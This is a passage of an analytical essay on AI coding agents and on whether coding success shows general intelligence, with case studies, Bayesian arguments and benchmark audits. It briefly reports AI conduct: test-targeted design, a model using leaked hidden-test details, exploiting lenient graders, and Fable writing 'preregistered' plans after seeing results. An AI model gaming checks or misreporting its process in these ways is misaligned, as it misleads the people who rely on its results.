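Demonstrations leave out the work of reviewing the code that AI tools produce in ordinary use. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer of memory management code for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers), gave up some of his duties in November 2026 because so many people were sending him bad AI-written changes. He said these were now "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. A month earlier he had complained that 1,000 such submissions were going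 to two or three people. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, still favours AI assistance, partly because the tools often avoid mistakes that experienced developers make. Both could be right, since an agent may write some excellent changes and reviewers would still have to read all the bad ones.

### Devin and the freelance job

The start-up Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" with its own command line, code editor and browser. In the company's demonstrations, Devin built and deployed a website, fixed bugs in open-source projects and set up training for another AI model.

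Wu, who runs Cognition, also published Devin's result on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. An automatic scorer runs each project's own tests on the system's changes. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the benchmark, or roughly 80 out of 570. The previous best was 1.96% for models that, like Devin, weren't told which files to edit, and 4.80% for models that were. But Devin could run its code and try again, while the earlier models had to write their change in one attempt, so some of the improvement came from the software around the model. Within weeks, researchers at Princeton had built an open-source agent around GPT-4 that solved about 12%, which makes Cognition's figure believable.

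Wu wrote that Cognition had given Devin real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, "and it could do those too!" The description of a video showing one of these jobs invited people to watch Devin get paid. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with what the customer had asked for. The customer wanted instructions for running an existing computer-vision model on a rented server, but Devin wrote and debugged code instead. Some of the files it repaired did not exist in the customer's repository, so Devin had presumably created them and then fixed its own mistakes. Brown did the job in about half an hour by following the repository's instructions with one line changed, while the timestamps in Devin's chat ran over many hours and into the next day.

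Brown refuted the claim about paid work but didn't challenge the benchmark figure or show how Devin would do on tasks its makers hadn't picked. Three developers at the research company Answer.AI spent a month testing it on such tasks. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks.

The team's first attempts went well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, and one team member had it build a planet tracker entirely from his phone. After that, tasks that looked similar failed for reasons the team couldn't predict. Asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, Devin got stuck parsing the page. It spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that doesn't allow it, and made up features the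 service didn't have. One developer worked on a feature with Devin for several hours, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

All five attempts to modify an existing project failed. A system that fixes 13.86% of such problems, the rate in Cognition's own test, would fail all five almost half the time, so anyone who relied on that test rather than the video would have expected roughly what Answer.AI found. The sample is also small, and with 3 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Three of the five jobs involved nbdev, an unusual development tool that Answer.AI relies on, so a firm with more ordinary tools might have had better luck.

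By early 2025, Devin had shown that an agent could sometimes set up its own workspace and complete a small job, which was much less than the word "engineer" implied.

### A browser that would not compile

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Wilson Lin reported in the company's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put the total at over three million lines and wrote that the browser "*kind of* works".

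Lin's most useful findings are about how to organise the agents. At first they all had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file, and 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The results improved when Cursor gave the agents different roles, with planners that looked for work and divided it up, workers that each did one piece, and a judge that decided whether to continue. People had designed this system through trial and error before the run that made the news.

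A pseudonymous developer, embedding-shapes, then tried to compile the published code and couldn't. The developer checked the last 100 saved versions and didn't find one that compiled cleanly. Others pointed out that the browser wasn't really built "from scratch", because it relied on existing components, including a web page parser from Servo, an established browser engine.

Cursor repaired the build within days and added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison got the browser running and found that it displayed real pages recognisably, though with glitches. Lin told him that the browser was a way to study large groups of agents and was never meant to compete with Chrome. Lin also said the agents had chosen the outside components themselves, since nobody had told them not to. Cursor said the broken versions resulted from its decision to allow a small, steady rate of errors, because requiring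 every change to be correct had slowed work badly.

This is a reasonable engineering choice, but the company could have disclosed it at the start and provided a version that compiled. Cursor did show that hundreds of agents can work on one large codebase for a week without the project collapsing. A browser may not need that many agents, however. Later that month, embedding-shapes used a single agent to build a simple one in three days, with about 20,000 lines of code.

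### A compiler with an answer key

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had set 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to work on a compiler for C, the language in which most of the Linux kernel is written. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the copies produced about 100,000 lines of code, for just under $20,000 in model fees. The result could compile Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites he tried.

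Carlini wrote almost none of the compiler himself, but he built the harness that restarted each agent whenever it finished a task. He spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if the tests allow it. The agents had no internet access, but they could compare their work with GCC, the standard free C compiler.

The project got stuck on compiling Linux. This is one enormous task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug, fixing it, and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in Claude's share of the files. Changing the selection let each agent track down a different bug. This method works only when a correct compiler already exists.

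In his announcement, Carlini himself reported most of the failings that critics seized on. His compiler still had to call GCC for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiled pieces into a finished program, were unreliable. Even at its best setting, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC with every optimisation switched off. Carlini wrote that he had tried hard to fix several of these problems but hadn't fully succeeded, because new features kept breaking old ones.

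Outsiders who examined the code found more problems. The first complaint filed against the project was that it couldn't compile "Hello world", the traditional beginner's program, because on some machines it couldn't find the standard header files. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler, compared it to a competent textbook implementation and noted that parts of the design seemed aimed at passing the tests. Other critics objected to the phrase "clean-room", which normally means that the builders haven't seen the original, because the model had very probably seen GCC's source code in training. These criticisms seem fair, but they also reflect how much agents had improved, since two years earlier the best ones could fix only one open-source bug in seven.

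### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and used Claude to translate it into Rust in 2026. Sumner (2026) begins *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by disclosing that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation.

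Unlike the other makers, Sumner needed the result. JavaScript frees memory automatically, while Zig leaves this to the programmer. Bun had to manage both kinds of memory, and in a passage of the post reproduced on the link blog skybrian, Sumner blames this mixture for many small memory leaks and occasional crashes. Rust's compiler rejects a large share of such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner had considered enforcing a strict coding style in Zig instead, but concluded that "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide."

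Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it, with nothing new for users in the meantime. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that such estimates are usually too low. The old program keeps gaining features while the team copies it, so nine months can easily turn into two years. Sumner's agents, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days at almost 49,000 lines a day, which is so fast that the old program hardly has time to change.

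The early reports don't quite match these figures. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* says the port took six days and passed 99.8% of Bun's tests. The article dates from May, when the work may not have been finished, and its line count may include comments or refer to the Rust version. Sumner's warning that he would very likely throw all the code away probably came before he announced the 99.8% result, although the article places it after. A forum commenter, legerdemain, quotes the warning and describes it as four days old. In it, Sumner complains about "302 comments about code that does not work", which would be an unlikely description of a port that passed 99.8% of its tests.

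People were watching the attempt before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Sumner had said publicly that he hadn't committed to the rewrite and wanted to compare the two versions side by side. Hundreds of people would have noticed if the port had failed, whereas the other four makers could have dropped a failure quietly.

The port of Bun to Rust involved extensive preparation. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which openly favours the port, lists a written porting guide, an analysis of how long each piece of memory stays in use, and a trial run on three files before the agents ported the rest. Some agents were also assigned to look for faults in other agents' work. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and most of the sophistication he describes is in Sumner's process.

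Willison also found good evidence that the port was in real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a copy of Bun. In July 2026 Willison searched the program that Anthropic ships to customers, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. At that point it had not yet reached an ordinary numbered release of Bun itself, only the experimental channel. So the first mass users were Anthropic's customers, most of whom presumably didn't notice the change, which suggests that the port worked well.

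### An operating system in eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations, the design of three electronic devices and a good deal of mathematics and physics. The most striking demonstration was an operating system. An Anthropic engineer asked for a prototype, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The system starts up and has Claude built in. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* mentions drivers, storage, windows, a login screen and an installer, and calls the system experimental.

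If the account is accurate, this is the most impressive of the five cases in one respect, because the agents started with an engineer's idea and had to make thousands of design decisions themselves. It is also the hardest to judge, because TechRadar and Business Today both relay Anthropic's description without reporting how the engineer worded the request, how often he or she stepped in, or whether there had been earlier attempts. TechRadar gives the price of the model's output, $40 per million tokens (fragments of words), but not the number of tokens the agents used. With more than 1,000 agents, the bill may well have been larger than Carlini's.

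Booting is a minimal requirement for an operating system. A useful one has to run other people's programs on their hardware for months without losing their files, and eight days is too short to test that. TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) covers a rival project that is easier to check. Gregory Kurtzer, who doesn't work for any of the big AI companies, had AI do almost all the coding for a kernel called Ginux and published the code. Ginux is meant to be compatible with Linux, so anyone can test it by running programs written for Linux, but this test can't be used on an operating system that isn't meant to be compatible with an existing one.

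### The five cases side by side

| | Devin | Cursor's browser | C compiler | Bun port | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | Cognition | Cursor | An Anthropic researcher | Sumner, who needed the result | An Anthropic engineer |
| Reference program or tests | Repository with working instructions | Web standards and existing browsers | GCC and standard test suites | The Zig version and its tests | None reported |
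| Human help | Not clear from the video | Design of the agents' roles; little during the run | Harness, tests and the method using GCC | Porting guide, memory analysis, supervision | The request; otherwise not reported |
| Attempts | Not reported | Several failed ways of organising agents | Earlier models fell short | Trial on three files, then the full port | Not reported |
| Time and cost | Many hours, into a second day | About a week; trillions of tokens | Two weeks; just under $20,000 | 11 days, against a year for a small team | Eight days; over 1,000 agents |
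| What outsiders found | Not the job the customer asked for; 3 successes in 20 other tasks | Did not compile at first; later showed pages with glitches | Works, but slow and fragile | In use inside Claude Code | Press relayed Anthropic's account |

Results were better when the agents had a better reference to check their work against. Bun had a working original and a large test suite, and it ended up in a product. The compiler had GCC and standard tests, and it worked with known gaps. The browser had long written standards, which a program can't simply run and compare itself with, and it "kind of" worked. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the models improved between January and November, so the references don't account for all of the difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from agents that work by trying things and checking the outcome, which is also why code suits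 them well.

Parnas would probably have seen the Bun port as a form of compilation. The half a million lines of Zig described completely and exactly what the new program must do, down to its quirks, and compilers have always translated such descriptions into other languages. On this view, Sumner used Zig as his "higher-level language" and Claude as an expensive compiler. An ordinary compiler couldn't have produced Rust that people can read and maintain, but the port still didn't require any person or machine to decide what Bun was for.

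Parnas's description fits the operating system least of all the demonstrations, since a request for a prototype is nothing like a programming language. If AGI means broad ability in unfamiliar conditions, this kind of demonstration is the most relevant. But facts that a reader would need in order to rely on it are missing, above all the wording of the request and the number of earlier attempts. Readers who already trust Anthropic could take it as strong evidence, while others can reasonably wait until outsiders have used the system for a while.

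### What later systems delivered

Most of what Wu promised in March 2024 was ordinary by late 2026. By the end of 2025, the best models solved about 80% of the tasks in a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, although that benchmark has serious flaws. Cognition reported in its own 2025 review of Devin that customers were accepting 67% of its proposed changes, up from 34% a year earlier. Those are the company's figures, and some of the increase presumably came from customers learning which jobs to give Devin. Cognition also described Devin as senior at understanding code and junior at carrying out the work, which was a more modest description than the one it used at launch.

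Devin's critics were right about Devin, but they would have been wrong to extend their criticism to coding agents in general. Husain and colleagues carefully wrote that they were sticking "for now" with tools that let the developer drive. About sixteen months later, Sumner was leaving agents to write tens of thousands of lines a day, but he still had the kind of control that mattered to Husain's group, because he had planned the work and could stop it.

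Progress since the browser and the compiler is harder to measure, because nobody repeated the same task. Anthropic used 16 agents to build a compiler in February and more than 1,000 to build an operating system in November, and an operating system involves far more kinds of work. But Carlini listed his compiler's defects in detail and published the code, so readers can tell fairly precisely what the February system couldn't do. Supporting a claim that the November system overcame those limits would require a similar list. Business Today reports one result that is closer to ordinary use. Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a software service from Python into Rust, and Anthropic says the new version starts about 26 times faster. As with Bun, there was a working original to copy.

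Answer.AI's month-long test of Devin would be easy to repeat with a current agent because the team published all 20 tasks. Most are routine jobs that a launch video wouldn't feature, such as moving data between two programs. One task, the job on the hosting service, is impossible, and an agent should recognize that and say so.

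## Why progress in coding surprises observers

A capability surprise is a performance well above what an observer expected of the system. Like Cowen's test of o3, it therefore depends on the observer as much as on the system. Someone who read in early 2025 that Devin had failed 14 of 20 ordinary tasks had good reason to be surprised the next year, when Sumner's agents translated half a million lines of Bun in 11 days.

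The economist Alex Imas observes in The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that every major release surprises people. If so, their expectations are too low, since a good forecaster would be disappointed about as often as impressed. Repeated surprise is mainly evidence of poor forecasting, and even a very surprising demonstration may reveal little about whether the systems are general.

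### Surprise and evidence

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is general, meaning that it is reliable across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The system then writes an impressive program. The observer thinks a general system would manage this 90% of the time, and a narrow one, good at software and little else, 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

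P(general | program) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 100 are general, and 90 of those can write a given program. But 540 of the 900 narrow systems can write it too, so only 90 of the 630 successes come from general systems. This result depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of narrow systems succeed.

| Chance that a narrow system succeeds | Probability of generality afterwards |
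|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

If the observer had instead thought the program almost impossible, with a 1.5% chance of success for a general system and 1% for a narrow one, the demonstration would be astonishing. Yet the probability of generality would still rise only from 10% to 14%. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) explain in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that a rational observer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9.

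Repetition can also mislead people. A narrow system that writes one impressive program can probably write nine more, so ten programs show little more than that the system is good at programming. An observer who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and end up about 87% sure that the system is general. A single success at something quite unlike programming could be stronger evidence of generality than all ten.

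### Why code improves early

Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, often with bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs. OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public projects to train Codex, its 2021 programming model. But there is also plenty of published law, medicine and fiction, so the supply of text can't fully explain the progress in coding.

A more important difference is that a computer can check code. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a problem that comes with tests, and two of them pass. A computer gives those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and the training software makes the model slightly more likely to write programs like those two. The software repeats this over many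 thousands of problems, and no person has to read the programs. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to train its R1 model, published in January 2025, checking mathematics against known answers and code against tests.

When a model is trained by comparing its attempts at the same problem, it learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. It improves most on tasks it already completes occasionally, and between two releases it can go from completing a task occasionally to completing it usually. An outsider who tried the older model once and saw it fail would have had no warning of this improvement.

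A test suite can check code, but not a legal brief. Developers can pay lawyers to grade briefs or have another model do it, but people are slow and often disagree, and a model can learn to exploit a lenient grader. Tests have a similar weakness, as Carlini found when he built his compiler. Even code can take too long to check. DeepSeek reported that it had made little use of reinforcement learning on larger software engineering jobs for this reason.

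A failed attempt at a program usually does little harm, so a model can make many attempts and keep the best, which a surgeon or a trial lawyer can't do. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt at each. When it had 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

AI developers are programmers who use their own tools all day, so they quickly notice what goes wrong and have an obvious reason to fix it. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though more code isn't necessarily more progress. The same article describes how Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who now works at Anthropic, handed a small language model to an agent. The agent cut the model's training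 time, another quantity that a computer can measure without human judgment, by 18%.

Steady improvement can also look sudden because errors compound over long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to 61% of attempts, and at 99.9%, to 95%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how a few percentage points of accuracy per step can make an unreliable agent useful.

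All of this raises the probability that a narrow system could produce an impressive program, which is 60% in the example. The broader evidence mostly fits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a survey of comparisons between people and AI, concludes that AI is overtaking experts fastest on bounded, well-specified tasks that are easy to evaluate. It also concludes that people still have an advantage in long projects, real novelty, learning from few examples and physical work, where robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. Its evidence on novelty is outdated, because it cites low scores from 2025 on the second ARC test, and the best models have since come close to a perfect score on the third.

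### What people infer from one success

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked each respondent to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

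For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of them as the survey went on. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified the one that had 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model's answer had been right was correct 60% of the time. So people generalise in fairly predictable ways. BERT also predicted that a belief would change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

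Vafa and colleagues then asked which of eight language models best matched people's expectations. Their score is higher when people are confident in a model's right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones, and they can give the wrong answers extra weight. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, but last, with 0.379, for a user who insists on 99% confidence. They concluded that the largest models can give people false confidence. That is plausible, but the differences were small in the 99% case, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with only 0.392. The comparison also used BERT's predictions of what people would think.

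*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers an explanation of why a good program might persuade someone that AI can practise law, even if most successes don't change people's minds about unrelated questions. In its experiments, people judged an AI by how hard its tasks would be for a person, and treated success at something difficult or failure at something easy as highly informative about its overall ability. Writing a compiler is very hard for people, so on this account an AI that writes one should impress them far more than an AI that answers an examination question correctly. Zaino, in *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, quotes Raux as saying that people overreact in both directions. Someone could therefore also dismiss a capable system because it miscounted the letters in a word.

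Nobody seems to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues with the models of 2026, and newer experiments on related questions have had mixed results. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. People who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they changed their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Biswas and colleagues consider the carry-over between tasks irrational, which seems too strict, because the same assistant did every task and its record on one could reasonably be evidence about the next.

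In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) directly tested how people react when an AI fails at easy tasks. They showed 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made its errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. The participants then bid for the chance to use it, with 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against Dreyfuss and Raux, because the simple and complex diagrams differed by only a few boxes. People can also trust an AI more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who used an AI agent trusted it clearly less to draft an email than to do low-stakes tasks, and they strongly wanted to approve the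 email themselves.

### The ELIZA effect, and performance without competence

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to treat a program as if it had human abilities or feelings because it uses language as people do. Gary Marcus says today's language models are "preying on" this tendency, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI. A prominent cognitive scientist says we're nowhere*.

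How a model is presented can strengthen this tendency. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that short videos could change which mental capacities people thought the models might have. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants overestimated how closely an AI's choices would resemble their own and other people's. Expertise may offer little protection. *Position* (2024), a paper on unscientific claims about AGI, argues that AI researchers face the same pressures as everyone else.

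The ELIZA effect explains less about reactions to code than about reactions to conversation, because whether a compiler can compile Linux doesn't depend on what people imagine about the system that wrote it. The effect matters when an observer sees a good program and assumes that the system behind it must be like a good programmer and have a good programmer's other abilities.

In a 2017 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described this mistake as confusing performance with competence. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, one can safely assume that the stranger knows roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether it is edible. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but couldn't answer such questions. Today's language models answer them easily, so they would pass if Brooks's questions were taken as a lasting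 test of competence. His warning against inferring competence from performance still holds, because the caption alone was never evidence that a program could answer the questions.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "keystone" as a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by fully understanding a concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere, for instance by defining a rhyme scheme correctly and then writing a poem that doesn't follow it. Exams work for people because people rarely fail in this way. If models do, a high score on an exam, including a programming test, is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

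### Matt Shumer's Monday

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". It had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that Fortune printed, Shumer (2026) wrote that his job no longer needed him for the technical work. He said he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished. The AI would write tens of thousands of lines of code, open the app, click through it and fix what was wrong, and he called the result "usually perfect". He said he had worked this way on Monday of that week.

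He then said that everyone else was about to have the same experience, and listed law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis and customer service. He relied on AI developers' own forecasts of one to five years.

Shumer's Monday would have looked much the same if the system were excellent at software and mediocre at everything else, so it is good evidence about software but weak evidence about medicine. His one piece of direct evidence from another profession came from the managing partner of a large law firm, who told him that AI was like having a team of associates on call and that he expected it to do most of his work before long. But Shumer also mentioned a friend, a lawyer, who kept finding reasons why it wouldn't work at his firm. Shumer accepted the partner's account as evidence and assumed the friend hadn't caught up, although either could have been right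 about his own work.

He also described the AI as if it had preferences, writing that it goes back and changes an app if it "doesn't like how something looks or feels", and keeps refining "until it's satisfied". This may only be shorthand, but it makes the software sound like a colleague. It is easier to imagine a colleague moving into law than a program doing so by repeatedly making changes and checking them.

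Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt*, accepted that AI completes complex tasks at record speed and mainly attacked Shumer's alarming tone. They consider AI a "genius coder in the pocket" of anyone with a smartphone, so they hardly dispute his inference but draw a happier conclusion. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, got closer to the problem by pointing out that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal, and that regulation, liability and slow-moving organisations affect how fast any technology spreads. Shumer had partly conceded the second point, since he expected licensed and heavily regulated work to hold out longer.

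Shumer's best defence is that developers worked on code first because they needed it themselves, and can now turn to other fields. Better evidence for his conclusion appeared within weeks. Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* reported in March that the latest models matched or beat experienced professionals 82% of the time on GDPval, a benchmark in which industry experts compare their work on complex tasks. GDPval covers far more than software, although its tasks come with clear instructions, which real jobs often lack. Mollick also noted that remarkably little had changed in most organisations.

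### Jaggedness in November 2026

Karpathy introduced the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, with no obvious way to tell which. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to develop together. In an example from the Indian Express, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

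When Mollick proposed the term "jagged AGI" in April 2025, he thought models were unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 9 November 2026, Mollick revisited the question in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judged that the model "almost" met this definition, but still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. He wrote that these gaps were no longer about simple errors, which made them harder to describe.

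Mollick deliberately tried tasks outside programming. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issue. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped before launching the newsletter, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them enough in return, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run the business.

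Mollick also had Fable rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate, but Mollick called it "joyless", and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

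In a research paper, Fable found that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and the work better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its plans publicly in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

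An automatic check would miss most of these faults. Fable had other agents compare the course's claims with their sources, but there is no comparable test for whether a website is dull or a paper too long. This fits the explanation from verifiable rewards, although it is one person's experience with tasks he chose. Several of the tasks also involved a lot of code, so they were closer to programming than they first appear.

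Mollick's claim that simple errors are no longer the problem also needs some caution. He found no major errors in the Auden course when he cross-checked it, partly with other AI systems. But he admits that no person has fully checked the research paper's results, and another model he used as a reviewer twice found problems that needed fixing. Errors may have become harder to find as well as rarer. Anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong about walking a car to the repair shop, but a mistake on page 140 of a statistical paper could go unnoticed for a long time.

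In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) recommends Mollick's post, especially to sceptics, and calls it a convincing demonstration. He relied on Mollick's honesty and had not tried any of the tasks himself, because he could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time.

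## Does skill at software show general competence?

Mollick tried Fable on work outside programming before he called it almost AGI. Many people who declare AGI after watching a coding agent instead rely on the argument that skill at software carries over to everything else. The clearest version is in Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay from early that year in which the venture firm defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The essay acknowledges that its writers are investors with no standing to offer a technical definition. They care about what an AI can do for a business, and a business owner mostly wants to name a goal and have the system find a way to reach it.

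On their account, anyone who figures things out needs some knowledge, the ability to reason about it, and the ability to keep trying until an answer emerges. Language models acquired the knowledge from their training text by 2022 and learned to reason with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Claude Code and other coding agents supplied the persistence, which the writers say had crossed a threshold only weeks before. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

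1. Coding agents do the work of expert programmers.
2. Doing that work requires the ability to figure things out.
3. The ability to figure things out carries over from software to other kinds of work.
4. So coding agents are the first AGI.

The essay doesn't set out its argument step by step, but the argument depends on every step, including the claim that the ability carries over to other tasks. A chess program can figure out how to win at chess, but Sequoia Capital would not call it AGI, because its ability is limited to chess.

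### Expert software work

In early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was the usual single measure of agents' skill at software. It contains 500 problems from the original SWE-bench, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. The best model solved 80.9% of the 500. But progress had slowed to six percentage points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or flaws in the problems.

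OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one.

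The audit also found errors that favoured the models. The problems come from public projects, so their solutions may have been in a model's training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and the exact fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required, using information from the project's later release notes.

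The audit identified about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and never guessed a hidden requirement would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest legitimate score. But a model that had not memorized the solutions might have scored well below 80.9%. The score therefore doesn't measure how close the models were to expert programmers, and sceptics can't cite the missing 19% against them.

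OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Software agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a team of engineers identified 249.

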